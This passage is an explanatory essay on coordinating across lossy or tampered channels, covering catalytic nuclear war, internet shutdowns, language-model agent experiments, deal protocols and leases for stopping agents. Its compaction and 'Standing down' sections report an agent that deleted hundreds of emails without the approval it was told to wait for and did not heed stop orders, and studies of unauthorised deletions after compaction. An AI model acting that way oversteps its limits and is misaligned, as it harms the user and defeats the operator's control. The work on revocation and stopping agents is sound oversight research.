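The fear of being wrongly blamed can be dangerous even if neither side blames the other. Suppose someone cuts B's warning system, and both A and B correctly conclude that a third party did it. A may still worry that B blames A and is about to strike. In Schelling's first model of surprise attack, a government should strike first if it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike. Under that rule, if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B blames A and will attack, A should attack, even though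 both know a third party cut the system. They lack common knowledge that neither blames the other. A direct line between them would help them get closer to common knowledge, so the third party has a reason to cut that line too.

If both sides know that a third party may be at work, they will be slower to blame each other, so a provocation is less likely to succeed. But either side could then attack and blame the third party.

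Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions. Leaders usually know when they have lost a data link, but they may act on false data without realising it is false. Schneider also argues that a highly centralised command network can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

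The argument that catalytic nuclear war is possible rests mainly on scenarios. The National Interest's *Can the World Avoid a Cyber-Nuclear Catastrophe?* reasons that attackers could disguise themselves as others when targeting nuclear command systems because they have already done so against non-nuclear targets. That is possible, but nuclear command systems are much harder to attack. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how difficult it is to gain remote access to them and control them covertly. It also warns that interference could confuse decisions in a crisis; so a third party who only wants to cause alarm does not need to control the systems.

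A third party may be able to interfere without breaking into anything. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that in the hours after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025, an AI-generated recording circulated on social media in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated with it, and they spread faster than intelligence services could check them. No nuclear war followed. The episode shows how quickly forgeries can reach both sides in a crisis, but it is not a known case of catalytic war because the Center's account does not establish that a third party made the forgeries to provoke a war.

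### Governments that cut communications

A government that shuts down the internet during protests is a third party disrupting the channel between protesters. For each protester, going out is the joint action and staying at home is the safe one, because a small crowd is easier to arrest. If protesters need messages to coordinate, a shutdown should keep them at home.

Many governments seem to expect this. Schneier (2025), in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, reports 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and at least 244 more in 2025 by the time of writing. According to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026), there was at least one shutdown on every day of 2025, and 64 shutdowns in 19 countries that year came during protests and political instability.

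#### Protests that continued

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, compared daily records of protests with shutdowns in African countries from 2017 to 2019. They found no strong and immediate effect in either direction. But when a shutdown came during a sustained series of protests, the protests generally surged or continued as before. In Ethiopia, the number of simultaneous peaceful demonstrations peaked on 29 November 2017, before a social media shutdown, and again on 19 December, in the middle of it.

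Sudan's government disrupted social media for 68 days from December 2018. Protests continued, some coordinated by an association of 17 unions and professional groups, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019.

Rydzak's earlier research on India linked local shutdowns to surges in violent unrest over the following days. Rydzak and colleagues also cite studies that found that there was more violence during disruptions in Syria, and that the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram became more closed and centralised after the army cut mobile phone networks.

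These patterns do not prove that shutdowns cause unrest, because governments tend to order them when they expect unrest to grow. Rydzak and colleagues say they did not set out to establish a statistical link. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a study of more than 500 shutdowns in India between 2012 and 2022, notes that there had been no causal evidence that shutdowns achieve their stated aims.

#### Evidence that shutdowns can work

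Some evidence from Myanmar points the other way. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control?* describes research that compared areas with different levels of internet access before and after that access changed. In the months after a military coup, reducing access led to fewer demonstrations but did not reduce other kinds of political conflict. This design handles the problem of timing better than a simple comparison of protests before and after a shutdown. The drop in demonstrations also fits the theory, since a mass demonstration depends on many people expecting one another to come.

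#### Why cutting the channel can fail

Under the coordinated attack theorem, agents can still follow a plan they made in advance. Protesters who have met in the same square every Friday for a month no longer need a message to do so, because going out has become their default. A shutdown then makes it harder for organisers to change the plan or call it off. This could explain why the African protests that already had momentum continued despite shutdowns, and it suggests that a shutdown is more effective before protests begin than after they have become routine.

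Protesters may also have other channels, such as the unions in Sudan. According to research by Navid Hassanpour, reported by CBS News, the loss of the internet and mobile phones in Egypt in 2011 forced people to communicate face to face. Many who had taken no interest in the protests went out to check on relatives or find out what was happening. Protests spread to new neighbourhoods, under local leaders who did not rely on technology.

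A national shutdown is itself a signal that almost everyone receives at the same time, and each person can infer that others have received it too. By cutting off private messages, the government may publicly reveal that it is afraid. People may not interpret the shutdown that way, especially if they think a fault caused it. Outside India, authorities acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025, according to Access Now's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*.

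### Experiments with language models

Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested what happens when AI agents get bad information from each other. Most involved altered messages or dishonest players, which cause different problems than lost messages do.

#### Lost and altered messages compared

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, office and programming tasks. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen model. The interference imitated accidents, so the study did not test the agents against an adversary.

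Among failed runs with complete records, every run that lost the evidence for the final decision showed an immediate sign of trouble. When that evidence arrived with parts missing, 76 per cent of the failures showed no such sign, compared with 26 per cent when its content was false. In these workflows, a recipient can notice that an expected message has not come, but may act on an altered message without noticing the change.

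#### Reversed choices

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used the stag hunt, a coordination game in which players can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the main setting, five players chose in turn. Players who chose Stag earned 4 if at least three chose it and 0 otherwise, while those who chose Hare always earned 2. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and all the players in a group used the same model.

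The simulation reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself, and made up a reason for each reversed choice. The other players did not know that anything had changed.

| Players whose choices were reversed | Success rate judged by original choices | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall in actual success comes directly from the reversals. If all five players choose Stag and the simulation reverses four of them, only one Stag is left. If all five had chosen Hare, the same reversals would have produced four Stags and the hunt would have succeeded. But the models also responded to what they saw. Players were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag if everyone before them appeared to have chosen it than if nobody had. With four players reversed, the honest player averaged 1.44 points,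 less than the 2 available from Hare.

In a smaller comparison, random choices replaced the reversed ones. In the first round, groups succeeded 82 per cent of the time with random choices and 61 per cent with reversed ones, but by the third round the success rates did not differ.

The main setting had no matching groups without corruption, so the size of the models' own response is uncertain. Because the simulation changed messages and actions together, the experiment also cannot separate the effects of misleading news from those of sabotaged actions.

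#### Players who lie

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports 720 trials of a stricter stag hunt with four players. Stag paid 10 if all four chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare paid 3. Before each of five rounds, every player broadcast one word. The six language models tested were Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All but the last date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

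In some trials, one player always said "stag" but chose Hare. Authentication would not have helped, because the lies did come from that player. The design made joint success impossible, so these trials are useful for showing how the other players reacted. They chose Stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round. This fell to 43 per cent in the second round and was still 38 per cent in the fifth, although they could see that the liar had cheated them and that Hare would have given them a higher payoff. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on Stag for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually did not.

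Other trials had no liar but hid some of the words, which is closer to message loss. In the ring, each player saw only two neighbours' words. In the star, one player saw everyone's words and the others saw only that player's word. The table shows how often all four chose Stag.

| Words each player could see | Players knew about the limits | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
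| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because the players worried about what they could not see. This matches the earlier calculation, in which suspecting a disrupter was enough to make A play safe. But the version of the instructions that disclosed the limits also prompted players to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other version also left out the number of players. Even when players could see every word, success differed by 30 percentage points between the two versions, so the wording must explain part of the result.

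### Redundancy, separate routes and public signals

Sending more copies of a message by the same route protects mainly against random loss. In the one-message plan with 10 per cent random loss, A can tolerate a 26 per cent chance that someone will block his message. If he sends many copies, random loss hardly matters, but he can still tolerate only a 33 per cent chance that someone will block them all.

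Separate routes help more if the disrupter cannot control them all. Suppose A uses two routes, no messages are lost at random, and A thinks that whether the disrupter controls one route is independent of whether he controls the other. A can then act even if he thinks the disrupter has a 57 per cent chance of controlling each route, because the chance that both fail is only 32 per cent. If whoever controls one route also controls the other, the second route does not help.

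Zhou and colleagues found the same limit in their AI systems. In one design, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the final decision. This second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the message on the usual route was lost, but it made almost no difference when the loss happened before the routes divided.

They also tested a safeguard that checked the evidence and requested a replacement if something was wrong. With one route, it rescued all 18 runs if only the first delivery was corrupted, but none if the fault also affected the replacement. With a second, unaffected route, all 18 runs succeeded in both cases. All 18 failed when the fault reached every route, which is the case a capable adversary would aim for.

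Some governments can do this easily. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Schneier and Zach Rosson as saying that it is simple to disconnect a country that has one mobile phone company, or only two cables to the rest of the world.

A signal that both sides can see limits the disrupter in a different way. If A and B each wait for a private message, he can deliver one and block the other, so that one of them acts alone. If they watch the same broadcast, and either both receive it or neither does, he can still stop both from acting, but he can't make one act without the other.

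The agents could also agree to treat the failure of their channel as a signal, as in Halpern and Moses's scheme of regular "OK" messages. This is safe if they respond only by doing something harmless, such as switching to another route, but if they respond by attacking, the disrupter decides when the attack happens.

Public signals need authentication even more than private ones, because a forged broadcast deceives both sides at once and leads each to expect the other to believe it.

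## AI agents negotiating and standing down over lossy channels

AI agents that do business over a network can lose messages even when nobody interferes with the channel. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that sends requests to the model, carries out the actions specified in its replies and stores the conversation.

In some ways AI agents are better placed than the two generals. They can resend a message with almost no effort and keep an exact log of what they have sent and received. They can usually synchronize their clocks to within a known error. Each agent can also let the other read the program that governs its side of the exchange.

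That program can fix the order of messages in advance. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, describe a language in which a designer specifies which agent sends what to whom. Software then derives each agent's program from this plan. Whatever the language models write, the derived programs cannot deadlock, meaning the agents never all end up waiting for one another. However, an agent can still wait for a message that the channel has lost.

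### Losses inside the agent

An AI agent can also lose a message after receiving it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The agent may lose whatever the summary leaves out.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It archived and deleted hundreds of them. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent later claimed to remember the instruction, but Yue had just repeated it in her question, so the claim is little evidence against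 her explanation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar task 100 times with one model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but after compaction it did so without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. In wider tests, the summaries kept 17 per cent of such instructions on average, but the rate ranged from 0 to 98 per cent depending on the method and the kind of conversation.

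Stronger models also lose instructions when their conversations are compacted. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. The models had lost about one rule on average after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The agents could recover much of their progress from their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The conditions of a truce or an instruction to stop could easily disappear in the same way.

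These results undermine the assumption that a recipient remembers every message it confirms. A general never forgets a message, so his confirmation shows the sender that he will know its content from then on. After compaction, an agent's confirmation shows only that it once had the message. An agent can make its confirmations as informative as a general's by saving each message to a file before confirming it, provided that its harness puts the saved text back into the context after every compaction. A tool tested by Wang and colleagues kept users' instructions separate from the summary in this way and preserved more than 90 per cent of them.

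It is less clear how often agents lose context in ordinary use. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,642 records of agents working together, in which 2.8 per cent showed a loss of conversation history.

If an agent's harness crashes just after paying a supplier and has recorded nothing about the payment, the restarted agent cannot tell whether it has paid. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, therefore recommends logging every action with outside effects before carrying it out. After a crash, the log shows which payment is in doubt, and the agent can ask the supplier about it. Joshi's own harness followed this rule but failed 14 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist.

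Ambiguous wording is another kind of loss. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents' messages have no guaranteed format and their meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. "Fifty works if you can deliver by Friday" could be an acceptance or a new offer. If the agents read it differently, they disagree about whether they have a deal even though every message arrived. They can avoid this by using a fixed form of acceptance that repeats the offer's terms.

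Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list misinterpretation and lost information among the main ways such systems fail. They also list an agent's wrong assumptions about what the others know, which directly concern common knowledge.

### Closing a deal

Suppose A, a buyer's agent, wants a machine from B, a seller's agent, and each message fails with probability 0.1:

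1. A sends an offer. A does not know whether it has arrived.
2. B receives the offer and accepts. B knows that both want the deal, but not whether A has the acceptance.
3. A receives the acceptance. A knows that both want the deal, but B does not know that A knows.

As with the generals, a further confirmation would only leave A uncertain instead. But the agents can choose which of them is left uncertain and how serious the consequences are.

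| Arrangement | Who may be left uncertain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance binds when sent | The agent that made the offer | It may be bound without knowing it |
| Acceptance binds when received | The agent that accepted | It may have to wait before delivering |
| Two-phase commit | Any agent that has promised to go ahead | It must hold its goods until it hears the decision |
| Ledger or escrow | Any agent that cannot read the result | Both must trust the ledger or a third party |

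#### Binding on dispatch or on receipt

Under the postal acceptance rule, both sides are bound as soon as B sends its acceptance. B then knows that there is a deal, but A may be bound without knowing it. Suppose B accepts half of the offers it receives and does not reply to the rest. If A hears nothing, the probability that A is bound is

(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9),

or about 8 per cent. If B accepts every offer, it is 9/19, or 47 per cent, the same figure as in the electronic mail game. These percentages follow from the assumed loss rate and are not measurements.

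If the acceptance binds only when A receives it, A always knows whether there is a deal, but B is only 90 per cent sure there is one. Sending three copies of the acceptance raises B's confidence to 99.9 per cent. Under the postal rule, three copies would reduce the 8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. It makes sense to choose the rule that leaves the doubt with whichever agent is harmed less by waiting, and to send extra copies to reduce that doubt.

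#### Offers with deadlines

Agent A may want to buy elsewhere if agent B is not interested, so A could say that its offer lapses at noon. If an acceptance binds when A receives it, A knows at noon whether it has a deal, and only A's clock matters. If an acceptance binds when B sends it, A may hear nothing by noon and still not know whether it has a deal, because the channel may have lost an acceptance that B sent at 11:59.

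With binding on receipt, B is still uncertain at noon, but the answer cannot change after that, so B can keep asking A until a reply gets through. If B can wait for the reply before delivering, and the channel eventually recovers, the uncertainty only causes a delay. The generals cannot use this method because they have to decide by dawn.

#### Messages that take effect only once

Resending an order is dangerous if the recipient might carry out both copies. Programmers prevent this by making the order idempotent, so that repeated copies have no further effect. The sender gives each order its own number and uses the same number whenever it resends. The recipient carries out the first copy and records the number with the result. If another copy arrives, the recipient returns the recorded result.

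Zhou and colleagues tested a safeguard that resent lost messages and suppressed duplicates. When a message was lost or delivered twice, the agents succeeded in every run with the safeguard and failed in every run without it. The safeguard made little difference when a message arrived with missing or incorrect evidence.

In another part of the study, network faults that duplicated packets did not directly cause duplicate messages, but retries consistently did. An agent that resends messages therefore needs to number them instead of relying on the network to remove duplicates. The harness should assign the numbers because a language model may get them wrong. Joshi notes that weaker models sometimes leave request identifiers blank or reuse them.

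#### Two-phase commit

Suppose A wants B's machine only if a haulier, C, can transport it. In his 1978 notes on databases, Gray also described a protocol for such cases, called two-phase commit. One computer acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks B and C whether they can go ahead.
2. Each agent that can do so sets aside what it needs, records a promise and answers yes. After that, it may not withdraw.
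3. If both answers are yes, the coordinator records a decision to go ahead and tells them both. If an answer is no or does not arrive in time, it records a decision to cancel.

An agent that has not yet answered can still pull out. But if B has answered yes and hears no decision, it must wait, which engineers call blocking. It cannot sell the machine to anyone else, since C may already be on the way to collect it, and it cannot hand the machine over, since the coordinator may have cancelled. Two-phase commit guarantees that agents never act on different decisions, but not that they all decide by a deadline.

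B could avoid blocking by cancelling on its own after an hour. But if the coordinator had decided to go ahead and its message to B was lost, C would arrive for a machine that B had sold to someone else. A bank that owns all the computers can wait, but competing companies may be less willing to let someone else's fault tie up their stock.

#### A shared ledger or escrow

Two agents can also let a third party complete the exchange. In an escrow, A deposits the money and B deposits the title to the machine. If both deposits arrive by noon, the escrow agent exchanges them. Otherwise, it returns any deposit it has received. A shared ledger, a record that both can read and neither can change alone, can do the same automatically. Because the exchange is completed or cancelled in one place, neither agent can end up with both the money and the machine.

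The connections to the ledger may still lose messages. If A gets no receipt for its deposit, it can resend the deposit under the same number. The exchange goes through even if A cannot read the result, because it does not depend on what A knows.

The original problem returns if the deal also requires joint action outside the ledger. Suppose B must deliver the machine at dawn and A must have a crane waiting then. One of them may have read the ledger while the other could not, just as a mediator's message may reach only one of two players.

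### Standing down

Yue also could not stop her agent from her phone once it had begun deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer and end the processes there. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice told the agent to stop, in different words, and readers told her that the software has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Neither report establishes whether her orders reached the model while it was working, and they may have failed because of their wording rather than the channel.

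*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that even after an order stops a model, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. A complete stop may require several companies to act at once, and none of the legal instruments the paper surveys provides for this.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to confirm that an agent has stopped without requiring every service to act at the same moment. Each service sets a fence, a point after which it refuses anything that relies on the withdrawn authority. Once every service has accounted for what it accepted before its fence, the operator gets a certificate that the agent has stopped. Like two-phase commit, the method allows an unlimited wait to avoid a dangerous mistake, so a broken connection can delay the certificate forever but cannot produce a false one.

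#### Authority that expires unless renewed

An operator does not need to send a stop order if the agent's authority expires on its own. Cary Gray and David Cheriton applied this idea in *Leases* (1989) to computers that keep temporary copies of shared files. A lease is a permission that ends at a stated time unless its holder renews it.

Suppose operator A lets agent B manage an inbox until noon, and their clocks differ by at most two seconds. B stops when its own clock reads 12:00:00. When A's clock reads 12:00:02, B's must read at least 12:00:00, so A knows that B has stopped. Both then know that B's authority has ended, without either having to send a message to end it.

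A lease can also work when the two clocks show different times. If the lease lasts five minutes, B starts counting when it sends its request, and A starts counting when it grants the request. A cannot grant the request before B sends it, so B's five minutes end first, however slowly the messages travel. The clocks only need to run at nearly the same speed, and B stops slightly early to allow for any difference.

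This does not contradict the coordinated attack theorem, since A and B can still disagree. If A's last renewal is lost, B stops while A thinks B may still be working. But B never works when A thinks it has stopped, as long as B obeys the lease. B could accidentally break it by checking the time, freezing for a minute and then deleting an email after its permission has expired, so it is safer for the mail server to check the expiry time itself and refuse late requests.

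The drawback of a lease is that it sometimes lapses when A wants B to continue. Suppose B tries to renew once a minute, and each message has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Both B's request and A's reply must arrive, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.81. The table shows the probability that a series of failed attempts ends a lease by accident.

| Attempts to renew before the lease ends | Chance that all of them fail | Longest wait for B to stop after A's last renewal |
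|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | About 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.7% | About 3 minutes |
| 5 | 0.02% | About 5 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 16 million | About 10 minutes |

With five renewal attempts per lease, an agent that works around the clock would still lose its authority by accident about twice a week. These figures assume that message losses are independent. An outage that lasts longer than the lease always causes the lease to expire.

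A false lapse does little harm if the agent only sorts emails, but an agent that controls a cooling system should not simply switch off the pumps. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should leave running when its authority ends.

Leases do less for two sides that distrust each other. Suppose A and B are now security agents at two companies. After a computer infection, each blocks the other's network traffic, and they agree that both blocks will end at 18:00 unless someone extends them. If all goes well, both networks reopen without another message. But if A discovers at 17:50 that the infection has returned, it is like a general who wants to call off an attack planned for dawn. Its warning may be lost, in which case B will reopen alone. Each also has to trust the other to honour the agreement.

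#### Standing down in stages

The two companies might try to build trust by reopening one server at a time. Suppose that reopening everything at once is the stand-down game with M = 1 and L = 2, and that they divide it into ten equal stages. Only A can tell whether each server is free of infection, and A's news about each one triggers automatic confirmations.

Each stage then offers a gain of 0.1 and a possible loss of 0.2. The loss is still twice the gain, so an agent has to be two-thirds confident that the other will open the server. After an unanswered message, it is only 47 per cent confident. By Rubinstein's induction, both agents keep the server closed.

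The prospect of later gains gives the agents no reason to open a server. No server follows the tenth, so both agents keep it closed whatever has happened before. Opening the ninth therefore cannot earn either agent anything at the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier server, back to the first. Smaller stages limit the damage from a mistake, but they do not make the risk more worth taking.

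Stages help if they lower the ratio of L to M. Suppose nine of the servers contain little of value, so the loss from opening one of them alone is only 0.05. The tenth contains customer records, and the loss from opening it alone is the remaining 1.55. The agents now need only one-third confidence to open each of the first nine, so they can open those for a total gain of up to 0.9 and still keep the tenth closed.

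Acting in stages can also help if each side can see what the other has done. In the version with ten equal servers, suppose B can test whether A has opened its side. A opens a server first, and B sees this, infers that the server is free of infection, and opens its own side. If the test always works, and A loses almost nothing in the short time before B follows, A can open the server without any doubt that B will follow.

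If the test fails one time in ten, A's action serves as the single message in the one-message plan, and A can be 90 per cent confident that B will follow, as long as neither expects a confirmation. The agents need to be able to observe the last step as well as the earlier ones. If they can check only the first nine of ten servers, they can open those nine but still face the original problem with the tenth.

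### Experiments with language-model agents

#### Agreement that comes too late

Language-model agents may fail to coordinate even when every message arrives. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could message only its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent had to give an answer. In one task they had to agree on 0 or 1, in another choose a single leader, and in a third form pairs. A group succeeded only if all its answers fitted together. The table shows the success rates for four of the ten models tested.

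| Model | Agree on 0 or 1 | Choose a leader | Form pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 30% |

The high scores for agreeing on a number do not show that the agents communicated well. Either number counted as correct, so agents that all chose 1 by default would have succeeded without reading any messages. The validity requirement in the coordinated attack problem excludes this trivial solution. The pairing task is a better test because an agent's answer has to fit its neighbours' answers.

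Grötschla and colleagues also read transcripts from four models. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other cases, agents chose a strategy at the start and followed it without telling their neighbours. Their analysis gives no frequencies for these failures.

The generals don't have this difficulty because they know their protocol before they part. The agents in *AGENTSNET* had to use the same messages to agree on a protocol and to do the task, all before one deadline. Giving agents a protocol in advance should prevent both kinds of failure, though Grötschla and colleagues did not test this.

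Larger groups did worse, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell almost to zero in networks of 100 agents. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

#### Lost messages

Zhou and colleagues dropped messages in tests of AI agents and found that the effect of a loss depends on whether the agents can get the information again. In one set of administrative tasks, a worker agent gathered evidence from a website and passed it to the agents that made the decision. In the two designs with only one route for this evidence, every run failed if the channel lost it. If the channel instead lost one of the website's earlier replies to the worker, between 35 and 76 per cent of runs succeeded, depending on the model and the design.

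The worker could often recover from the earlier loss by looking again. In 82 of 110 such runs with one model, the worker obtained a later result, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The 28 runs without a later result all failed.

Across several kinds of fault, replacing the language model fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the failed runs, while adding a second route for the evidence fixed 19 to 27 per cent. This fits the theory, since better reasoning cannot supply an observation that never arrived. But the study compared only three models, none among the strongest available, so a better model might find more ways to recover the information.

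The agents in this study also followed a fixed workflow and had nothing to lose by acting alone. The results are therefore relevant to agents that follow a protocol, as in the coordinated attack problem, but they do not show whether language models would take the risks in the electronic mail game.

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues delayed network traffic by a fixed amount. The message arrived late in 58 per cent of runs, and the recipient gave up waiting in the other 42 per cent. Lost packets and broken connections also made recipients give up. An agent that gives up waiting for a reply therefore cannot tell whether the message is lost or still on its way. It can safely resend an order under the same number, but if it places a new order elsewhere, it may end up with two machines.
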